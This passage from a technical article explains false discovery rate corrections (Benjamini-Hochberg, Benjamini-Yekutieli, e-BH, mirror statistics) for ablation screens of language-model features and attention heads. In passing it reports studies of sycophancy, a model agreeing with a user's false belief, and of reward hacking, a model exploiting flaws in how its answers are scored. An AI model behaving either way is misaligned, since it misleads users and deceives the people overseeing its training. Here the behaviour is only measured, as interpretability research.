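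A Bonferroni correction at the same level of 0.1 has a cutoff of 0.01 and selects only two candidates. Holm's procedure also selects two, because the third-smallest p-value, 0.032, is above its cutoff of 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

Many papers give adjusted p-values, often labelled q-values. A candidate's adjusted p-value is the smallest target q at which BH would report it. For the third candidate this is 0.0875, because a target of 8.75% is enough to report the first four.

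In the earlier example of 32,768 features, the Bonferroni correction found about 7 of the 328 causal ones. With BH at q = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.0002, and the researcher can expect to find about 59 causal features along with six or seven false positives.

### Why the rule works for independent tests

The estimated share of false discoveries makes the rule plausible but does not prove that it controls the FDR. The proof sums each null candidate's contribution to the FDR.

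Suppose the third candidate in the table is null. Given the other nine p-values, BH will report five candidates if it reports this one. It therefore reports this one whenever its p-value is at most 0.1 × 5/10 = 0.05, which happens 5% of the time for a null candidate. The candidate is then one of five on the list, so its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01.

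Now suppose the other p-values had been weaker, so that a list including this candidate would have only two members. The candidate would then need a p-value of at most 0.02, but it would make up half the list. Its contribution would be 0.02 × 1/2, which is again 0.01. For a list of any length R, the contribution is

(qR/m) × (1/R) = q/m.

Adding this up over the m₀ null candidates gives an FDR of q × m₀/m, which is never more than q. If half the candidates are causal, a target of 10% produces an actual FDR of 5%. When the p-values can take only a few values, as in a sign-flip test on a small sample, the FDR can be lower still.

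The proof assumes that a null p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time, whatever the other nine p-values are. This step needs independence and can fail when the tests are dependent. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is one remedy.

### How small a p-value can get

When only one of 32,768 candidates has a strong effect, BH with q = 0.1 reports it only if its p-value is at most 0.1/32,768, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is smaller than some tests can produce.

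The smallest p-value of a two-sided sign-flip test on n prompts is 2/2ⁿ. With 19 prompts, that is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly too large. With 20 it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so 20 prompts suffice if the ablation moves the score in the same direction on all of them.

Prompts where the ablation changes nothing do not count towards the 20, because flipping the sign of zero has no effect. This matters for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are inactive on most inputs. A feature that fires on 10 of 200 prompts cannot have a p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002, however large its effect on those 10.

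A test with N random draws cannot produce a p-value below 1/(N + 1), so a lone discovery requires at least 327,679 draws. Sign flips take little compute because they only change the signs of stored differences, but each random control requires running the model on all the prompts again with a different ablation.

The controls have to be a separate set that the researcher has reason to regard as null. If the researcher instead used the candidates as each other's controls, ranking each feature's effect among all m features in the layer, the feature with the kth largest effect would have a p-value of k/m. This is always above the BH threshold of qk/m, so BH would never report anything.

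The t-test has no such lower limit on its p-values, but it relies more heavily on its assumptions far out in the tail. With 20 prompts, a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶ requires a mean difference about 6.5 standard errors from zero under the t-distribution, compared with 4.7 under the normal distribution. Twenty differences provide almost no information about whether either distribution is accurate that far out.

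The requirement is easier to meet when many candidates have strong effects, because the BH threshold rises with the number of discoveries. With 100 discoveries, the threshold is about 0.0003, and 3,276 draws per candidate are enough. With 1,000 draws per candidate, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and BH cannot report anything unless at least 328 candidates pass together. A researcher who finds nothing in such a screen may have missed a hundred strong effects. It helps to calculate beforehand the smallest number of discoveries that BH could report with the planned number of prompts and draws.

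### Filtering candidates before testing

Testing fewer candidates also makes the threshold less strict. If a researcher tests 2,000 of the 32,768 features, a lone discovery needs a p-value of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, about sixteen times the original threshold. Whether this is legitimate depends on how the researcher chose the 2,000.

Suppose 10,000 candidates are all null. A researcher measures their effects, keeps the 500 with the largest average effects in either direction, and applies BH at level 0.1 to those 500 using the same prompts. Their p-values will all be below about 0.05 and spread evenly between 0 and that value, so the kth smallest is about 0.05k/500. The BH threshold is 0.1k/500, twice as large, so BH reports all 500, and all are false discoveries. If the researcher had applied BH to all 10,000 p-values, it would have reported nothing in nine studies out of ten.

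A filter is harmless if it is independent of the p-value for null candidates, so that among the null candidates that pass it, p-values below 0.05 still occur at most 5% of the time. Choosing features by their effects on one set of prompts and testing them on an independently drawn set meets this condition. Dropping features that never fire on the evaluation prompts also meets it, because ablating them changes nothing and their p-values are all 1.

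*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* excludes features that are active at fewer than five positions in the text. This filter is safe in a sign-flip test, because how often a feature fires does not depend on whether ablating it raises or lowers the score. For a null candidate with symmetric differences, the signs are random even when the sizes are known. A researcher can therefore also average the absolute changes across prompts, keep the features with the largest averages, and run a sign-flip test on the same prompts. Filtering on the absolute value of the average change is not safe, because that value depends on the signs.

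Some studies avoid the problem by changing the prompts or the task between selection and testing. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the top 0.1% of neurons by their estimated importance for one task, ablates them, and measures how much accuracy drops on other tasks. It omits results for the original task because they would "trivially show an effect".

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) selects ten SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names and ablates each on held-out prompts. When the right answer was the name a feature responds to, ablating that feature cut the answer's advantage by 0.67 logits on average. Ablation had almost no effect on other prompts. Because the features were selected on different data, selection does not bias these measured effects. A BH correction would need to cover only ten tests, but any conclusion would apply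 only to those ten features.

A valid filter can still discard the most important candidates. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Previous work had traced the effects of 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the clearest biological labels. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 active features in one layer and counted how many later features each one affected. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no biological label, so the earlier filter could not have selected them. Labeled features made up 60% of the top 20 and 54% of all the features, so a label was a poor guide to importance.

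### What published studies count as one test

Readers need to know what counted as a test to interpret a claim that results survived a BH correction. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* surveys 3.9 million features in six models, but its main causal result rests on 208 tests, one for each layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. Each test checks whether ablating the layer's single-token features lowers the logit of their token more than ablating matched random features does. After BH correction at 5% across all 208 tests, 178 layers passed.

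Each of the 178 discoveries is a layer, and about nine would be false on average if the FDR were at its 5% limit. The features in these layers have not individually passed a test. The paper also checked 2,872 single-token features from LlamaScope, an SAE family in which 59 of 64 layers passed. Ablating a feature lowered its token's logit in 88.3% of cases, so about 336 features did not have the expected effect.

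A layer that fails the test may still contain causal features. The number of single-token features per layer ranged from 1 to 328 in Llama-3.1-8B. If a layer has one such feature and one control, a one-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.5, so the layer fails regardless of the feature's effect.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applied BH to tests of interventions on whole sets of attention heads. The study concerns sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Pandey picked the heads whose activity changed most both when a user stated something false and when the model judged a false statement on its own. There were 13 such heads out of 208 in Gemma-2-2B and 57 out of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B. Testing three interventions on the set in each of six models gave 18 tests, and 14 had adjusted p-values below 0.05.

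Two of the four failures came from Qwen3-8B, which already agreed with the user on every prompt, so no intervention could raise its agreement rate. The starting rate is known before any intervention, so Pandey could have excluded these two tests. The third failure came from replacing the chosen heads' outputs with averages in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey attributes it to a low starting rate of 3.5%, but this explanation is doubtful because another intervention raised the same rate by 27 percentage points. The fourth came from the same replacement in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey suggests that other pathways compensated for the missing heads.

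The correction covers these 18 results but not the choice of heads. The corrected results support the claim that the sets of heads affect sycophancy in most of the models, but they do not show which of the 13 or 57 heads matter.

The tests in a family can also address quite different questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran 153 tests across 37 analyses of Geneformer and a similar model called scGPT. Of these tests, 58 were descriptive. Kendiukhov applied BH at 5% to the p-values of the other 95, and 63 remained significant.

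Some of the tests measured the effect of ablating Geneformer's attention heads. The study ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched known relationships between genes. Ablating the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 made no significant difference to how well the model's attention scores predicted the effects of switching off genes. Ablating 20 random heads caused a small but highly significant drop. Other tests in the family compared species, cell types and ways of scoring gene pairs.

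Pooling all the tests this way makes the threshold for each one depend on unrelated results. With 63 of the 95 tests surviving correction, the BH cutoff is 0.05 × 63/95, or about 0.033. A separate exploratory analysis in the same study found that attention scores were more accurate for nine "master regulator" genes than for nine others, with a p-value of 0.011. Kendiukhov corrected this result within its own family of 11 tests, where its adjusted p-value was 0.12, and did not count it as a discovery. In the pooled family, it would have counted as one because its unadjusted p-value is well below the cutoff.

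Both families are valid, but they support different statements. An FDR of 5% across the pooled results allows about three false discoveries among the 63, and all three could be in the analysis a reader cares about. Someone interested only in the ablation results needs a correction within that group. Kendiukhov tried three other ways of grouping the tests and reports that the main conclusions did not change. That is a useful check, but it is better to choose the family before seeing the p-values.

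### Corrections feature by feature

None of these three studies corrects across every feature or head that could have been a candidate. Several others correct across individual features, but mostly when testing something other than an intervention effect.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested all 24,576 SAE features in one layer of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts, and they used a t-test to compare each feature's average activation on the failures and the successes. They chose Holm over BH because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand and wanted stricter control of errors. After the correction, 146 features remained significant.

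The feature with the largest difference was labeled "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only on prompts in which the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution on these prompts. If the feature had been causing the failures, the model should have improved, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two.

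The feature that passed the Holm correction did fire more on the failed prompts, so the result was not due to chance. But the prompts used only eight objects, so any feature that responds to "keys" would separate failures from successes. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

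*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses BH to look for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. The method reconstructs the reward that a model seems to have learned and splits it into contributions from SAE features. A permutation test then checks whether each feature's contribution is unusually large on known examples of hacking. These contributions are exact parts of the reconstructed score, but they do not measure how ablating a feature changes the language model.

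The test also illustrates the resolution problem. It typically uses 1,000 permutations and leaves out the added 1, so a feature whose statistic is more extreme than every permuted value has a p-value of zero and passes BH at any target. About one null feature in 1,000 will do so by chance, which gives about 33 false discoveries in a dictionary of 32,768 null features. With the added 1, BH would make no discoveries in most such studies.

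*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses BH to help identify SAE features whose activations change when experimenters suppress a gene. Its ablation analysis is separate and covers only 50 features. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) applies FDR control to the effects of ablation, at a level of 1%, but across brain locations rather than model features. It ablates parts of a language model and tests, for each of tens of thousands of voxels, whether the model has become worse at predicting brain activity there. A discovery is a voxel whose prediction depends on the ablated part.

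Ahmad and colleagues come closer, because they controlled the FDR across 81 individual neurons and directions. But they tested how these parts reacted to a change elsewhere, not how ablating each part affects the output.

Kendiukhov's exhaustive study of Geneformer ablated every active feature in a layer but used a cutoff on effect size instead of p-values. An effect on a later feature counted as significant if it was sufficiently consistent and its standardised size, the average change divided by the standard deviation, was above 0.5. Of roughly 56 million possible connections, 1,393,850 met these criteria. If the study's 20 cells are the independent draws, an effect of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. For BH to select that many connections at q = 0.1, their p-values would have to be below about 0.0025, which corresponds to effects of almost 0.8 or more, so some of the reported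 connections would probably not pass.

Researchers seldom combine exhaustive ablation with a full correction, partly because of the computing time. Tracing all 4,065 features on 20 cells each took 17.7 hours. The earlier study of 30 features used 200 cells per feature, and at that sample size the exhaustive version would have taken about a week. Language models and their SAEs are often larger. A valid filter reduces the number of candidates, leaving more computing time to test each one on the many prompts that a small p-value requires.

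## Correlated features and results checked while they arrive

The proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) assumes independent tests and a sample size fixed in advance. A screen of model features can violate both assumptions. The features belong to one network and researchers usually measure them on the same prompts, so the estimated effects are correlated. Researchers also tend to check results during an experiment and stop once the evidence seems strong enough.

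### Why the estimates are correlated

Suppose a researcher ablates features A and B separately on the same n prompts and averages the change in the score for each feature. The correlation between the two averages equals the correlation between the two changes across individual prompts. A larger n makes both averages more accurate but does not reduce this correlation.

Overlapping directions are one source of this correlation. In the first-order formula that Guo and colleagues use, the effect of ablating a feature at one position is minus the feature's activation times the slope of the output along its direction. If two features fire together and point in similar directions, these products are similar, so an unusual batch of prompts shifts both average effects the same way, or in opposite ways if the directions are opposite.

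Shared pathways also make ablation effects correlated. Two attention heads may pass information to the same later component, so ablating either one matters more on prompts where the answer depends on that component. The correlation is positive if both heads support the right answer and negative if one supports a wrong answer.

Sparsity limits the correlation between features' effects. If two null features never fire on the same prompt, at least one of them has zero effect on every prompt, so their effects are uncorrelated. Since most sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are inactive on most prompts, a screen probably contains clusters of strongly correlated candidates among many weakly correlated ones.

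### Which kinds of dependence BH tolerates

BH also controls the FDR under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, this means that a larger p-value for a null candidate never makes large p-values for other candidates less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed estimates satisfy PRDS if no null candidate is negatively correlated with any other candidate. Features with opposing effects can break this condition.

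Two-sided tests can violate the positive-dependence condition even when every correlation is positive. If two estimates are positively correlated, a large positive value of one makes a large positive value of the other more likely and a large negative value less likely. A two-sided p-value treats both extremes alike, so the usual proof fails. Statisticians still believed for about twenty years that BH controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests with any correlations, because simulations kept supporting this.

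Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an example in which 96% of the candidates are null. One random factor shifts all the null estimates in one direction and all the causal estimates in the other. When the factor is strongly negative, the causal estimates move further from zero, so BH reports more candidates and loosens its cutoff. The null estimates also move away from zero, so more of them pass the looser cutoff. With a target of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04% when there are enough tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof.

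That excess is tiny, but it can be larger in other cases. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs cases in which a target of 10% gives an FDR of about 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. The ratio of the FDR to the target grows without limit as the target shrinks. Nobody has shown that these are the worst cases in general. Lei proved matching upper limits for small targets, but only for models in which a single shared factor produces all the correlation.

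Negative correlations barely raise the FDR of one-sided tests when every candidate is null and no correlation is positive. In *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, Lyu and Wang (2026) show that the FDR in this case is at most about q + q²/2 for a small target q. With a target of 1%, that is about 1.005%. But they also construct an example with eight tests, some null and some causal, where the FDR is 1.05 times the target.

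Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved an upper limit on the false discovery rate that does not grow with the number of tests, provided correlations fade with distance along a list of the tests. Genes along a chromosome have such an order, but the numbering of SAE features is arbitrary. The limit is also too loose to use. For 10,000 two-sided tests with correlations no larger than about 0.06, the limit is 97% when the target is 10% and every candidate is null.

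### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

With no assumption about dependence at all, the FDR of BH can be far above its target. Consider one null candidate among m, and divide the range of p-values that BH could accept into slices of width q/m. If the p-value falls in the kth slice, which happens with probability q/m, BH reports the candidate only when the list has at least k members. The candidate then makes up at most 1/k of the list. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion (FDP) is therefore at most

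(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

The sum in brackets, H_m, is close to the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction runs BH at a target of q/H_m instead of q, which keeps the FDR at or below q under any dependence among the p-values.

For 32,768 tests, H_m is about 11, so a 10% target becomes 0.9%. With the ten p-values from the earlier example, which start with 0.001, 0.008 and 0.032, H_m is 2.93 and the thresholds are 0.0034, 0.0068, 0.0102 and so on. Only the first p-value is below its threshold, so BY yields one candidate, compared with five under BH.

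The Bonferroni correction, which reported two candidates, is also valid under any dependence. BY's threshold for the kth p-value is k/H_m times the Bonferroni cutoff, so with 32,768 tests BY is more lenient than Bonferroni only if it reports at least 11 candidates. In the example with 328 equally strong causal features, BH would find about 59 of them on average. BY would find about 10, as would Bonferroni at a level of 0.1.

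BY suits problems in which the dependence is too complex to describe. Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran (2016), in *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm*, applied it to the edges of a causal graph learned from data, where each edge's p-value combines the results of many other tests. Genetics researchers rarely use BY, although their tests are also correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, attribute this partly to a belief that the correction reduces power too much. They describe the use of plain BH throughout science as an implicit bet that it is safe.

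### Could the network supply a dependency graph?

Nguyen and Fithian developed a method for researchers who know that some tests are independent of others. It requires a dependency graph in which each p-value is independent of the whole set of p-values it has no edge to. Neighbouring p-values can depend on each other in any way.

The decision on a candidate must not depend on its neighbours' p-values. For each set of candidates with no edges between them, the basic version, IndBH, treats every other p-value as 1 and applies BH. It reports every candidate that passes in at least one set. If no edge joins two of the candidates that BH would report, IndBH reports the same candidates as BH.

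With the ten p-values, a single edge can reduce the number of candidates IndBH reports. If the only edge joins the fourth and fifth candidates, IndBH reports four candidates instead of five. If it joins the first and second, IndBH reports only those two, because the other three had passed only when both were counted. The loss is unusually large in this example because the p-values are so close to their thresholds. In simulations with correlated blocks of 100 tests, an improved version of IndBH had nearly the same power as BH when there were many blocks.

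Two heads with no connection between them can still have correlated effects, because both effects depend on which prompts the researcher drew, so a network's wiring diagram can't serve as a dependency graph. Even two features that never fire together are not fully independent, since any prompt that activates one doesn't activate the other.

The researcher can instead draw a separate, independent set of prompts for each candidate. The p-values are then independent, and BH's original guarantee applies. Testing 32,768 features on 200 prompts each would take about 6.6 million prompts. The number of model runs would roughly double, to 13 million, because the candidates could no longer share the unablated runs. This is feasible for next-word prediction on ordinary text but not for a task with only a thousand hand-built prompts.

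As a compromise, small groups of features could share prompts. With random groups of eight, the screen would need about 820,000 prompts, and the dependency graph would have edges only within groups. IndBH could then use a graph that is correct by design.

### E-values as winnings from a bet

Checking results early raises the chance of a false positive even when the prompts are independent. If a researcher runs a two-sided z-test at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the prompts and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 14%.

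E-values can avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Wang and Ramdas (2020) use the term in *False discovery rate control with e-values* for betting scores, likelihood ratios and related quantities.

Suppose a researcher starts with one dollar and, before each prompt, bets half of their current money that the ablation will lower the score. A correct bet multiplies their money by 1.5 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the ablation is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected amount stays at one dollar. If the ablation lowers the score on 80% of prompts, the dollar typically grows to about $1,700 after 40 prompts.

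This bet tests whether increases and decreases are equally likely, not whether the average effect is zero. A bet that depends on the size of the change can test the average, as long as the score has known limits. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee multiplies the money by 1 + λ(B − μ) after each prompt, where B is the observed score, μ is the average being tested and λ is the size of the bet.

The running total is an e-process. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true.

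### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure uses e-values in place of p-values:

1. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(qk).
3. Report the k candidates with the largest e-values, or none if no k qualifies.

In the proof, R is the number of candidates e-BH reports. Each reported candidate has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the reported null candidates, so it is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all null candidates. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of null candidates. This bound holds however the candidates are correlated, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the variables are dependent.

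The same argument allows a researcher to discard candidates after looking at their e-values, for any reason, as long as m in the formula remains the original number. The argument also covers e-values that are slightly wrong. If their expected value under the null hypothesis is 1.05 instead of 1, the limit on the FDR rises by at most 5%, for example from 10% to 10.5%.

When researchers stop collecting data, they have to use the e-values at that moment, not the highest values reached along the way. Collecting more data can therefore remove a discovery. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, simulated two dependent null hypotheses and found that using the peaks raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the target. One valid way to use the peaks is to replace each with its square root minus 1, but this greatly reduces them, so a peak of 1,780 counts as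 only 41.

### Six features in GPT-2 small

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies e-BH to individual SAE features. Khera tested whether each candidate feature is necessary for the behaviour by building an e-process from paired runs of the model with and without the ablation. Most of the studies using BH lacked this kind of test, which corrects across features and tests the effect of the intervention itself.

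In a synthetic task with known causal features, the procedure made no false discoveries in any of 10 random seeds, at a target of 5%. It recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects. The absence of false discoveries is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because if one run in twenty contained a false discovery, ten runs would still contain none about 60% of the time.

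Khera then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH reported six features, while a knockoff method reported none on the same data. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but a fitting interpretation doesn't independently prove that a feature has a causal effect.

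A lone discovery among 89 candidates needs an e-value of at least 89/0.05 = 1,780. When six features pass together, each needs at least 1,780/6, or about 297. If the bet stakes half the money each time and ablating a feature lowers the score on every prompt, the feature's e-value passes 297 after 15 prompts and 1,780 after 19.

The guarantee covers only the 89 candidates. A lone discovery among all 24,576 features of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's SAE would need an e-value of 491,520. Because winnings multiply, the same bet would reach this after winning on 33 prompts in a row. A much larger screen therefore needs relatively few extra prompts for each strong feature, but the researcher also has to run prompts for thousands of weak ones. The researcher can save computing time by stopping early on candidates whose bets are losing.

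### Intervals for the size of an effect

A list of discoveries doesn't show how large the effects are. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives a range for an effect's size, but its guarantee applies only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity uses confidence sequences, which are intervals with at least a 95% probability of containing the true average at every sample size simultaneously.

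The simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes, with less for larger ones. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives this sequence a margin of ±0.070 after 2,000 prompts, compared with ±0.030 for an interval for a sample size fixed in advance. Allowing checks at any time therefore more than doubles the width.

Betting produces much narrower intervals. For every possible average μ, the method bets against the claim that μ is the true average. It removes every μ whose bet has multiplied its starting money by at least 20, and the remaining values form the interval. Unlike the Hoeffding version, this method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

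Asiaee tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small by copying their activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. Copying the activations of one set of 13 heads restored about 97% of the behaviour. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that average restoration was at least 90%, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. After 2,000 prompts, the betting margins were about ±0.005. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 10 to 30. These reductions come from cases in which nearly every score was close to 1, so betting would probably help less with a feature whose effects are erratic.

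The method also permits adaptive sampling, in which the researcher tries more of the interventions that seem likely to reveal a failure. A plain average would then overrepresent those interventions. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by the intervention's intended probability divided by its actual probability, so an intervention sampled three times as often as intended gets one third of the weight. Mixing the adaptive choices with ordinary random ones keeps the weights from becoming very large.

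Adaptive sampling does not always save time. Establishing 90% agreement between the digit-recognition network and its reduced version took 131 samples with adaptive sampling and 64 without. Asiaee found adaptive sampling more useful for discovering failures than for confirming that a high score is reliable.

A confidence sequence covers one quantity chosen in advance. For a screen of many components, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction or an e-value method, and names the e-value method as the next step. Khera's study applies an e-value method to single features.

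### What the extra validity costs

The table shows how many prompts each method needs before it can report a feature whose ablation lowers the score on every prompt. This idealised case has 32,768 features and a target of 10%. The first three rows use a one-sided sign test, and the last two use the bet described above with different stakes.

| Method | Valid under any dependence | Allows early checks | Prompts if it is the only discovery | Prompts if it is one of 100 |
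|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH | no | no | 19 | 12 |
| Bonferroni | yes | no | 19 | 19 |
| BY | yes | no | 22 | 16 |
| e-BH, staking 50% | yes | yes | 32 | 20 |
| e-BH, staking 90% | yes | yes | 20 | 13 |

With the larger stake, e-BH does almost as well as BH, but only if the score doesn't rise on any prompt. A single rise would cut the winnings to a tenth, compared with a half under the smaller stake. The researcher has to choose the stake before seeing the outcome, so a poor guess about how consistent the effects are will reduce power.

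Converting existing p-values into e-values usually loses more power. A standard conversion is 1/√p − 1, which turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of about 31. With ten candidates and a target of 10%, a lone discovery requires an e-value of at least 100. None of the ten p-values in the earlier example leads to a discovery with this conversion.

Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, observe that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it misses candidates it could have reported. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every procedure with valid FDR control is equivalent to e-BH with suitable e-values. The loss therefore comes from the e-values rather than the e-BH rule. When the e-values' distribution under the null hypothesis is known, Wang and Ramdas multiply them by a constant without losing FDR control.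 For one type of likelihood ratio and a target of 5%, the constant is 1.37 under any dependence and 7.88 under PRDS.

For a screen with a fixed number of prompts, BH is defensible if a later experiment will check the list. In Lei's constructions, the false discovery rate exceeds a 10% target by at most about five percentage points, although the true worst case could be higher. If the researcher expects only a few discoveries and needs a firm guarantee, Bonferroni is simple and loses little power. The case for e-BH is strongest when each model run takes a lot of compute and the researcher wants to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

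## Mirror statistics from two halves of the data

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure needs a p-value for every candidate, and e-BH needs an e-value. Computing either value requires some knowledge of how a null candidate's results vary by chance. With a mirror statistic, the researcher instead estimates each effect on two separate halves of the prompts and checks whether the estimates have the same sign. The signs nearly always match for a strong causal candidate, but only about half the time for a null one. The number of mismatches is therefore a rough estimate of how many matches are due to chance.

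*False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for choosing variables in a regression. The method builds on the Gaussian mirror, which perturbs one variable at a time instead of splitting the data.

### Scoring the agreement

Let b₁ and b₂ be a candidate's estimated effects on the two halves. Its mirror statistic is

M = sign(b₁b₂) · f(|b₁|, |b₂|).

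The first factor is +1 if the estimates have the same sign, −1 if they have opposite signs, and 0 if either is zero. The function f must treat both halves alike and increase with the size of each estimate. Common choices are the sum, the product and the minimum.

| b₁ | b₂ | M with the sum | M with the product | M with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | +0.56 | +0.078 | +0.26 |
| 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.036 | −0.17 |
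| 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.52 | +0.010 | +0.02 |

The third candidate ranks close to the first under the sum but far below it under the product and the minimum, which are large only when the effect is clear in both halves. Dai and colleagues proved that the sum gives the highest power in an idealised case where the estimates are normal and independent and all causal candidates have the same effect. When the signs match and the halves are equal in size, the sum is twice the average effect over all the prompts, so these candidates rank in the same order as they would using the full dataset.

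### Why null candidates balance around zero

Suppose a null candidate has b₁ = 0.21, and b₂ is as likely to be +0.17 as −0.17. If the size of M is the sum |b₁| + |b₂|, M is equally likely to be +0.38 or −0.38. The same holds for every other pair of sizes, so the distribution of M is symmetric about zero. Only one of the two estimates needs a symmetric distribution, because flipping the sign of either one flips the sign of M.

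The argument also requires b₁ and b₂ to be independent. Computing both from the same prompts would make them identical, so M would never be negative. Even a weak correlation matters, because two normal estimates with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 56% when r = 0.2, compared with 50% under independence.

A slight asymmetry does less harm. If a null candidate's estimate is positive 55% of the time in each half, the signs match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

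### The cutoff

Symmetry means that about as many null candidates have M above t as have M below −t. The researcher cannot see which candidates are null, but the null candidates below −t cannot outnumber all the candidates there. This gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion (FDP):

estimated FDP = (number with M < −t) / (number with M > t).

The rule takes the smallest t at which this estimate is at most the target q and selects every candidate with M above that t. The table shows how the estimate might change with t in one screen.

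| t | Candidates above t | Candidates below −t | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 900 | 210 | 23.3% |
| 0.15 | 640 | 88 | 13.8% |
| 0.20 | 460 | 40 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 290 | 9 | 3.1% |

With a target of 10% and only these four cutoffs, the researcher would choose t = 0.20 and report 460 candidates. The estimate tends to be slightly too high because a few weak causal candidates also fall below −t.

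### What the guarantee assumes

Dai and colleagues proved that the rule controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under these assumptions:

- The two estimates for each candidate are independent.
- For every null candidate, at least one of them has a distribution symmetric about zero. Approximate symmetry is enough if it improves for all null candidates together as the data grow.
- The null candidates' mirror statistics are continuous and only weakly dependent on each other, so that the number above any cutoff stays close to its expected value.
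- The number of candidates is large. The guarantee is a limit as this number grows.

They also assume that some cutoff achieves the target, which excludes screens without any causal candidates. If every candidate is null, the one with the largest |M| is equally likely to have a positive or negative M. When its M is positive, a cutoff just below that value gives an estimated false discovery proportion of 0/1, so the rule reports the candidate. The rule therefore makes a false discovery in at least half of such screens, whatever the target.

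Adding 1 to the number of candidates below −t fixes this. *A New Procedure for Controlling False Discovery Rate in Large-Scale t-tests* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2020) shows that the corrected rule controls the FDR exactly for any number of tests, provided that the measurements have symmetric distributions and are independent between candidates. However, at a target of 10%, the rule cannot report any candidates unless at least ten pass. At 5% it needs twenty, so it could not have produced Khera's list of six features in GPT-2 small, which used that target.

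### A worked proposal for ablation effects

No published study appears to have used a mirror statistic to screen the internal parts of a language model. The nearest relative is Enkhbayar's screen of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which used knockoffs. Dai and colleagues named neural networks as a subject for future work. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that still needs testing on real models:

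1. Draw the prompts and divide them at random into two halves before measuring any effects.
2. Ablate each candidate on every prompt and record the change in the raw score.
3. In each half, divide the average change by its standard error.
4. Combine the two results into M and apply the cutoff rule with the added 1.

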